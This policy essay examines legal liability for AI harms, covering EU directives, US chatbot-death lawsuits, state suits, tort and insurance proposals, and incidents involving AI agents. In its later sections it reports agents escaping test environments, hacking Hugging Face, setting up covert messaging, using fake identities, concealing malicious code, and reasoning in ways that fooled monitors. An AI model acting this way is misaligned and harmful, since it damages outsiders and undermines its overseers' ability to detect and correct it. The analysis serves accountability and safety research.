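The directive is also fairly clear about who is responsible for a modified model. Suppose a firm takes an open-weight model, trains away its refusals and sells the result as a companion app. If the change is substantial and the original developer had no control over it, the directive treats the firm as the manufacturer. The firm can escape liability by showing that the defect lay in a part it didn't change. The original developer can also be liable if its model was a defective component that it agreed to have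 built into the app. But the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity, so the person harmed may have a claim only against the firm that sold the app.

A company can normally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. If the developer keeps control of the model after release, for example by updating it on its own servers, the defence depends on what was discoverable throughout the time it had control. Once users have reported a fault, the developer can't rely on having been unaware of it at launch.

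### The European law that never passed

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached certain duties, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The directive would have covered claims by businesses and harms such as discrimination, which the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

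In Parliament on 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagreed about the directive's withdrawal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which don't yet apply.

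The new product rules already cover AI software that injures someone, so the phone charger is not the best example. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. She wants a liability act that covers the development of AI, and the product rules apply only once a company supplies a product. If a model breaks into another firm's computers while its developer is still testing it, the rules don't apply because the model isn't on the market, and the firm couldn't use them even if it were. The AI Act can lead to a fine, but it doesn't compensate the firm.

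Some people on the centre-right also see gaps. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Uuk names the German MEP Axel Voss among those who have discussed these gaps. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough.

Bringing back the 2022 proposal wouldn't solve the whole problem, because claimants would still have to prove fault. The proposal's presumption about causation would help them little if nobody has decided how careful a company must be when it tests a model.

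### Chatbot deaths in American courts

A lawsuit against Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, established the pattern in America. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed, including claims for wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Garcia could pursue claims about the app's design and lack of warnings, which the judge distinguished from complaints about ideas expressed in the app. The broader question of whether a chatbot is a product is still open, according to Mondaq.

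Google also had to stay in the case. The families argued that it had substantially participated in developing the technology, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. American law can hold a component supplier liable on that basis, so a similar argument might apply to a model developer whose staff help a customer build a product. A developer that only sells access to its model would have a better defence.

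In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle the case, so no jury heard it (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). ABC 17 News reports that they also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The families presumably got some redress, but other developers did not learn which design choices were unlawful.

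OpenAI now faces a much larger group of cases. A California court coordinated the first twelve in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm. Most public attention has gone to teenagers, but the cases also involve adults, whom age checks alone would not have protected. Five of the eight cases discussed in the coordination motion concerned deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults, the oldest aged 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

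In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while a similar state case continued (Daily Journal, 2026). Both cases include strict liability and negligence claims.

No case about a death linked to a chatbot appears to have reached a verdict by the end of October 2026. So far, judges have mostly ruled on whether a claim can continue, and at that stage they have to assume that the claimant's allegations are true.

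### Free speech and Section 230

Developers also have two defences that a ladder manufacturer lacks. One is the First Amendment to the American constitution, which protects speech. Courts have often refused to hold publishers and film-makers liable for what people did after reading or watching their work, and Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words deserved the same protection. Judge Conway was not persuaded at that early stage. According to Futurism, she wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

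An appeals court may reject that reasoning. People have a right to receive information as well as to speak, and someone who asks a chatbot about politics has an interest in the answer even if no human wrote it. Claims about design are easier to defend, because a court could require a break reminder or an age check without deciding which ideas a chatbot may express.

The other defence is Section 230, a 1996 law under which an online service is generally not liable as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It protects Facebook when a user posts a lie. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the law is hard to apply to it. According to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the disputed content.

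*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) overstates the rulings when it reports that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. Character.AI didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, and the judge in the coordinated OpenAI cases still has to consider it. The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, in which a court allowed claims over AI-generated ads to continue. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think this could make it easier to sue companies that give advertisers generative tools, though other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

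Even without these defences, a claimant can lose under ordinary law. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that the court relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors and on ChatGPT's warnings, which the court thought would stop a reasonable reader from taking the answer as fact. Giving weight to OpenAI's efforts encourages developers to improve their models, but giving weight to warnings encourages them to add a disclaimer, which is easy to do and does little to help the teacher whom a chatbot calls a thief.

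Delaware judge Meghan Adams was more willing to let a defamation claim continue. In July 2026 she refused to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, who says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal (2026), she applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased the chatbot against him, and he bases this partly on the chatbot's own output about its programming. Such output is very weak evidence, but the judge declined to reject the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence.

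### When a user attacks someone else

A shooter killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused on weapons and on where and when he would find the most victims. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the men killed, sued OpenAI. The company denied wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also relies on the First Amendment, but Joshi says the amendment cannot shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

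American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect strangers from a criminal. One exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's supreme court held that a therapist may have to take steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI would say that it is not a therapist and that no employee read the messages. But its computers processed all of them, and it could have software look for signs of an attack. Courts rarely had to consider whether this kind of processing amounts to knowledge in cases about earlier products, because a gun manufacturer, for example, doesn't hear what its customers intend to do.

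A duty to warn could have bad side effects. If a company becomes liable because it noticed a threat, it has a reason to monitor less. If it becomes liable for every threat it misses, it may report many harmless people to the police, including novelists and people with intrusive thoughts. A narrower duty would be to train the model not to help once a user has made a violent purpose clear. This would keep the conversation private and give a court a specific failure to examine.

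Courts can also act before an attack. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying she was in immediate danger from her former boyfriend, who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. A California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She knew who was threatening her and which model he used, but few victims of fraud or cyberattacks know either.

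### Lawsuits by the states

Eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public that its products were safe. The complaints cite the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app, guardrails that users can easily get around, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

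Under many consumer-protection laws, a state can win penalties by proving that a company deceived customers. It doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. But the penalties go to the state, and a company might respond by promising less rather than by making its model safer.

Besides money, the states have asked the courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that would set a condition on future models, much as a licensing authority does, but with no technical staff and evidence from only one company.

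Florida had already gone further, suing OpenAI in June for negligence and product liability as well as unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). In September it asked a judge to halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company added safety measures, according to Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026). Texas sued later in October and also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

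The precedent for the eight suits against OpenAI is the litigation over social media. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement in which Meta resolved claims over children's safety, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. But 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out, so OpenAI is under less pressure to settle for a similar sum.

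### Proposals to widen liability

Legislators could settle some of these questions by statute. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. This would help a company if a model attacked its computers without being instructed to. Whether it would help Joshi is less clear, because a person decided to carry out the shooting and ChatGPT's part was to answer questions.

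Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that Altman has suggested a liability framework covering companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks without human help, and that he raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a rule would apply to a few powerful models and leave out most of the products that people are suing over, since a chatbot can encourage a delusion without any hacking ability.

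California has passed narrower laws. Since January 2026, a company there can't defend itself by saying that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Because the legislature chose the precaution, a court doesn't have to work out from scratch what a careful company would do.

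### Ball and Weil on tort law

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy writer Dean Ball argues that tort law should not be the main way to govern the most advanced models. He argues that juries would have difficulty defining how careful a developer should have been, that fifty state court systems could give different answers, and that a developer would learn the standard only by losing a case. Ball instead proposes that the government license private bodies to set and check safety standards. These bodies would certify developers who choose to apply, and certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

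A study of medical implants by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo gives this argument some support. After lawsuits over failed implants in the early 1990s, companies that supplied the plastics in them faced much greater legal risk, and some stopped selling to implant makers. The study found a large drop in new patents for implants, including types not involved in the lawsuits. A model developer similarly supplies a component to thousands of firms and earns only a small fraction of what they earn, so it might refuse to serve hospitals or schools rather than risk a lawsuit. But implant makers could not easily find other suppliers, whereas firms that use AI have several developers and open-weight models to choose from.

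In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that claimants wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a company can take all the usual care and still impose a large risk on other people. Under strict liability, the company would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

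Weil also proposes charging developers for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe when their systems cause a smaller harm. Suppose an incident caused $2 million in harm but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the developer could have paid only $50 billion of that, a court would add one ten-thousandth of the remaining $950 billion, or $95 million, to the $2 million.

The additional damages depend on the estimate of one in 10,000, which experts could dispute. If one side's expert puts the chance at one in 1,000 and the other's at one in 100,000, the damages are either $950 million or $9.5 million. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional, and Weil's would be more than 47 times the loss. Courts may take account of the harm that nearly happened, so his method isn't necessarily unlawful,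 but a legislature would probably have to authorise it. The method also works only if a smaller harm comes first, and a pathogen designed with an AI model might cause no small outbreak before the large one.

Ball and Weil disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Weil is most concerned with disasters that would hurt people who never agreed to the risk. A company's promise to follow industry standards does little to protect those people if the standards are poor. Ball is more persuasive about ordinary misuse, where a developer could be sued over almost anything a customer does. The families' suits fit neither description very well. In those cases, a court can ask whether the company ignored its own warnings about vulnerable users, as courts have done with other products for decades, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

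Protection from lawsuits would be easier to justify if the licensed body had to publish its tests and lost its licence when they proved inadequate. Even then, if the protection covered claims over misuse, someone like Joshi could sue only the shooter.

### What insurers can add

Insurance might make liability work better, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the companies it insures, demand precautions and charge careless ones more. Weil would require developers to buy insurance, which would also guarantee some money for victims.

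Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers prevent harm. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers often regulate safety better than governments, because they have detailed data on claims and lose money if they misjudge a risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers do much less to prevent harm than this suggests, because research into safer practices is expensive and rivals can copy it for free. Raising the price, limiting the payout or excluding the risk is often cheaper for an insurer.

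Insurance data helped make American anaesthesia safer. From the mid-1980s, anaesthetists studied insurers' files on malpractice claims and found that many patients had been injured because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen. Better monitoring would have prevented many of these injuries. The profession adopted monitoring standards, and both injuries and premiums fell. The method worked because there were many similar claims and an insurer could easily check whether an operating theatre had monitoring equipment.

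Claims over chatbots and self-harm could eventually give insurers useful data of this kind. But insurers have no past cases of catastrophic misuse from which to set a price, and one event could produce claims against all of them at once. They would also learn less from seeing that a model has a filter than from seeing that an operating room has an oxygen monitor, since a filter that stops last month's jailbreaks may fail against a new one.

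Some insurers are already avoiding AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A company that loses its cover has more reason to be careful, but its victims may be less likely to be paid. Compulsory insurance would protect them only if some insurer were willing to sell it, perhaps with the government covering the largest losses, as happens with American nuclear power.

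### Whether lawsuits have changed the models

AI companies have certainly changed their products after being sued, but other pressures were usually present too:

| Change | Earlier lawsuit | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine family's, August 2025 | A federal inquiry into chatbots and children, and a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats, November 2025 | Garcia's, October 2024 | The same inquiry, and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
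| OpenAI keeps an alleged stalker's account suspended, April 2026 | The former girlfriend's, days earlier | None needed, because a judge ordered it |
| OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Dozens of families' and Florida's | Meta's settlement over children's safety the same month |

Only the account's continued suspension clearly resulted from a lawsuit. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the judge ordered the company to keep it suspended. Character.AI announced its ban a year after Garcia sued, but one day after two senators introduced their bill. On the day the Raines filed their complaint, OpenAI said parental controls were coming, so it had probably started work on them earlier.

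Publicity may have a similar effect. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, and without a court order, Meta said it would train the chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers, and to avoid the subjects of suicide and self-harm.

Lawsuits may still have contributed to the other changes. Reporters and senators relied heavily on what the families said in their complaints, and Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025. A company's internal messages could show whether its lawyers or its safety staff pushed for a change. But such messages often become public only at trial, and Character.AI and Google settled before trial.

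It is even harder to tell whether the changes protected anyone. Companies report that they have introduced parental controls, but not how many deaths or crises the controls prevented. A teenager can open another account or switch to an app with fewer limits. An outside researcher could learn more by testing models with the same long conversations before and after each lawsuit, and comparing companies that were sued with those that weren't.

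Cars provide better evidence that liability can affect safety. When some American states limited drivers' liability for accidents by introducing no-fault insurance, traffic deaths rose by about 10%, according to a 2004 study by the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia. Several states made the change at different times and others never did, so Cohen and Dehejia could compare them. AI developers sell much the same model everywhere, so comparing states is much less useful for AI.

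Nearly all the changes in the table protect people who can identify the chatbot that hurt them, or whose families can. There is little sign that lawsuits have made developers do more against voice-cloning fraud.

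## How agents that act on their own change the balance

An AI agent can act through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, so it can harm people who have never used it. They may notice only a strange login or a missing file, and not know which company's model was responsible.

The agent may also finish doing the harm before anyone reviews it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days without human intervention, according to The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026). That is an average of nearly three actions a minute.

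Refusal training teaches a model to recognise a harmful request, but in this case nobody made one. OpenAI had told the agents to solve security exercises in a closed test environment, and the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers there. Since the task was legitimate, a built-in limit would have had to stop the method the agents chose.

An agent's method can be hard to judge because each step can look harmless. Suppose someone asks an agent to get a change accepted by a software project. The agent might read about the person who approves changes, open an account and post a comment supporting the change. Those steps are ordinary, but opening five accounts and having them praise one another's work is deceptive. A filter that examines one comment at a time would miss the deception.

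Long tasks also give a filter more chances both to interrupt harmless work and to catch an attack. Suppose a filter wrongly stops one harmless step in 1,000. That might be tolerable in a chatbot, but a harmless task of 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one interruption. If the filter made a tenth as many mistakes, the chance would still be about 10%. For an attack with 50 suspicious steps, a filter that catches each step only 10% of the time would catch at least one in more than 99% of attacks. These figures assume that the checks are independent, which they aren't if the same excuse gets past the filter every time.

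### The Mythos 5 test

British testers at AISI saw this kind of harm in July 2026, when they ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise in 10 of the runs. The report counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

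In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

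AISI had made the conditions unusually permissive to measure what the models could do, leaving internet access on and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

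The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. That is a fair reason not to assume that a customer's agent would do the same. But switching off the filters didn't remove the model's training, which is supposed to stop it from deceiving strangers even without other safeguards. That training failed to keep the model within the exercise in nine runs.

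### What the replays found

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise, so it might have misunderstood who they were. To test this for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) replayed the worst run in a simulation. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

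After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction in a summary may carry less weight than one from the user. Still, the model had plenty of information indicating that the maintainer was real.

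Mythos 5 often explained this information away. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, but a human who uses such tools would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", since honest mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

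Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Many companies check an agent by having another model read its reasoning, and reasoning full of excuses can make that model less likely to flag a problem. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident.

The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

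| Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 appear to show much less of this behaviour, which suggests that developers can train it away. But those models also identified alignment tests more often, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. If a model behaves well because it detects signs of a test, it may not behave well in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

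The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet. GPT-5.5's figure of zero offers limited reassurance, because when that model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles that a more capable model might get past.

### Asking a model and watching it work

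The replays are also the closest thing to a current comparison between agents and chatbots. Six of the seven models, all but Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

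Older tests of openly harmful requests also found weaker refusals in agents. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful tasks to models that could use a web browser. Models that refused harmful instructions in conversation often carried them out as agents. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63.

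Refusal rates also varied widely between developers. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on malicious tasks that take several steps. Without any jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%. These models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data. Whatever the cause, a regulator who tests a model only by asking it questions could approve an agent that recognises harm and causes it anyway. If a law requires testing before release, the tests need to include long tasks with tools, some of them impossible to complete honestly.

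### The break-in at Hugging Face

Impossible tasks played a large part in what went wrong at OpenAI. The company was running 898 security exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

The agents weren't supposed to discuss anything, but they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server. They got out onto the internet and began looking for solutions on other companies' systems, with some searching for weaknesses and others for passwords. One noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated until a third agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the exercise would also check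 how they had found it.

Neither refusal training nor the test environment stopped the agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests, and maintains in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be right, but guardrails on public products don't protect outsiders from an agent that attacks them from inside the laboratory.

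The dates show how much depended on people noticing:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the exercises but advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised the internal server and takes it offline |
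| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents did it |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face spotted the intrusion, worked out from its logs what the intruder had touched, and reported the break-in to the police. But the logs could show only what had happened, and when Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. It learned the answer because OpenAI investigated its own systems and came forward.

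Other people were affected as well. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May. OpenAI says it has no evidence that its agents' activity on Hugging Face in late May was connected to the July break-in, but the account takeovers were intrusions on those users either way.

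As far as is known, Hugging Face has obtained only information and help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's work on the investigation and repairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. If it sued for those costs, it would have better evidence than most claimants, because OpenAI has published a detailed account of the warnings its staff missed. If an agent's owner kept quiet, the victim would have nobody to sue, and the bills in Congress to widen liability wouldn't change that.

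OpenAI has also since restricted internet access, isolated its tests more strictly and spent more on monitoring. Redress may have been modest, but the incident led to better prevention, at least at the company that caused it.

### Who has to report an incident

The victims of the Mythos 5 test similarly learned about it from the people who had run it. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had approached and to remove what the agent had left behind.

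Anthropic had to scan roughly 141,000 records of past tests to find three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems after being told, wrongly, that they had no internet access. The scan missed some records, and in August 2026 the company discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company has notified everyone affected, though the fourth victim did not hear from Anthropic until some seven months after the incident.

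The Record reports that the disclosures by AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic raised questions about disclosure standards as well as liability. The main European standard is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that follow it. The first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure.

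The article doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. A provider could report promptly and accurately to the AI Office, and the owner of the computers might never hear of it. Data-protection law already makes companies warn people when a leak of their personal data puts them at high risk. Legislators could similarly require a provider whose agent enters someone else's system to tell the owner within, say, three days.

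Near misses may also fall outside the duty. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The maintainer rejected Mythos 5's code, so the attempt probably led to none of these. A regulator would surely still want to know about it, just as aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions.

The Act has another gap for unreleased models. It mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which gives the authorities a firmer basis for acting. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a lawyer might also argue that a test stops being exempt once it reaches the real internet. OpenAI didn't intend this, and it isn't clear whether intent matters.

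The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may show how the authorities read these provisions. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gained that power only on 2 August 2026, after the break-in. None of the money would go to Hugging Face or the owners of the stolen accounts, though they might benefit if an investigation established facts they could use in court.

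### Agents designed to obey the law

If victims have trouble finding out who is responsible for an agent that harmed them, there is more reason to stop the agent before it does harm. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws, including at least the core of criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse instructions to break them.

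O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about an agent that is loyal only to the person giving it orders, which they call an AI henchman. An employee whose boss orders a burglary may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An agent does not fear prison and may have no conscience. Punishing its owner afterwards works badly if the owner is hidden or poor, and worst if the owner is a government with legal immunity, so they are especially concerned about agents that exercise state power. They propose that the law impose duties on agents directly, without giving them rights.

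The proposal to hold agents to existing law has advantages over a company's list of forbidden requests. The law covers most serious harms, including many that no developer would think to list. Legislatures and courts made it in public, which partly answers the complaint that a handful of companies decide for everyone what a model will refuse. It also applies to whatever method an agent chooses, even when the request itself is harmless.

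Whether an act is legal often depends on facts that an agent can't check. Breaking into a computer is a crime unless the owner has hired the intruder to test its security. Mythos 5 concluded that its target was part of the exercise, and if that had been true, the attack might have been lawful. A cautious agent could require proof of permission before touching any system, but this would make work harder for security testers, who already run into too many refusals.

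The replays suggest a more basic difficulty in getting agents to act on the rules in the middle of a difficult task. Mythos 5 could usually tell that the attack was wrong when asked, and one of OpenAI's agents recognised that it was probably acting without authority. Both models apparently had enough knowledge of the rules, so teaching a law-following agent more law might do little to make it act on them. One practical step would be to stop the agent before any risky action and ask it separately whether the action is allowed, or ask another model that has no stake in finishing the task.

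### Identifiers and logs

Other proposals are designed to make harm traceable, on the assumption that agents will sometimes cause it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers logging what an agent did, monitoring it while it works, and giving it an identifier that shows others which agent they are dealing with. Identifiers and logs would help redress most, because a victim could use the identifier to find out whom to contact and the logs as evidence.

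If the traffic from OpenAI's tests had carried an identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day. But the agents worked partly through other people's accounts, and an agent that can steal an account may also be able to remove its identifier. It would be safer for OpenAI's network to attach the identifier where the agent can't reach it. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers would leave the identifier off. Websites could refuse access to agents without an identifier, but they would first have to tell agents from people.

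Logs helped two companies investigate incidents in 2026. OpenAI used its records to connect its agents to the break-in, and Anthropic could find an incident from January only because it had kept the records until August. A company that deleted them after 30 days would never have found it. Keeping logs also carries risks, since the log of a customer's agent may contain medical details or business secrets. A record of the agent's reasoning may be full of excuses, so the log should record each action separately.

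Anthropic and OpenAI control their own logs, so a victim has to trust the company's account of what happened. Both companies voluntarily let METR, an independent research organisation, examine their incidents. A rule could require a company to preserve its logs after a credible complaint and let an outside investigator read them in confidence, which would protect customers' privacy.

### A wrong purchase, with and without a way back

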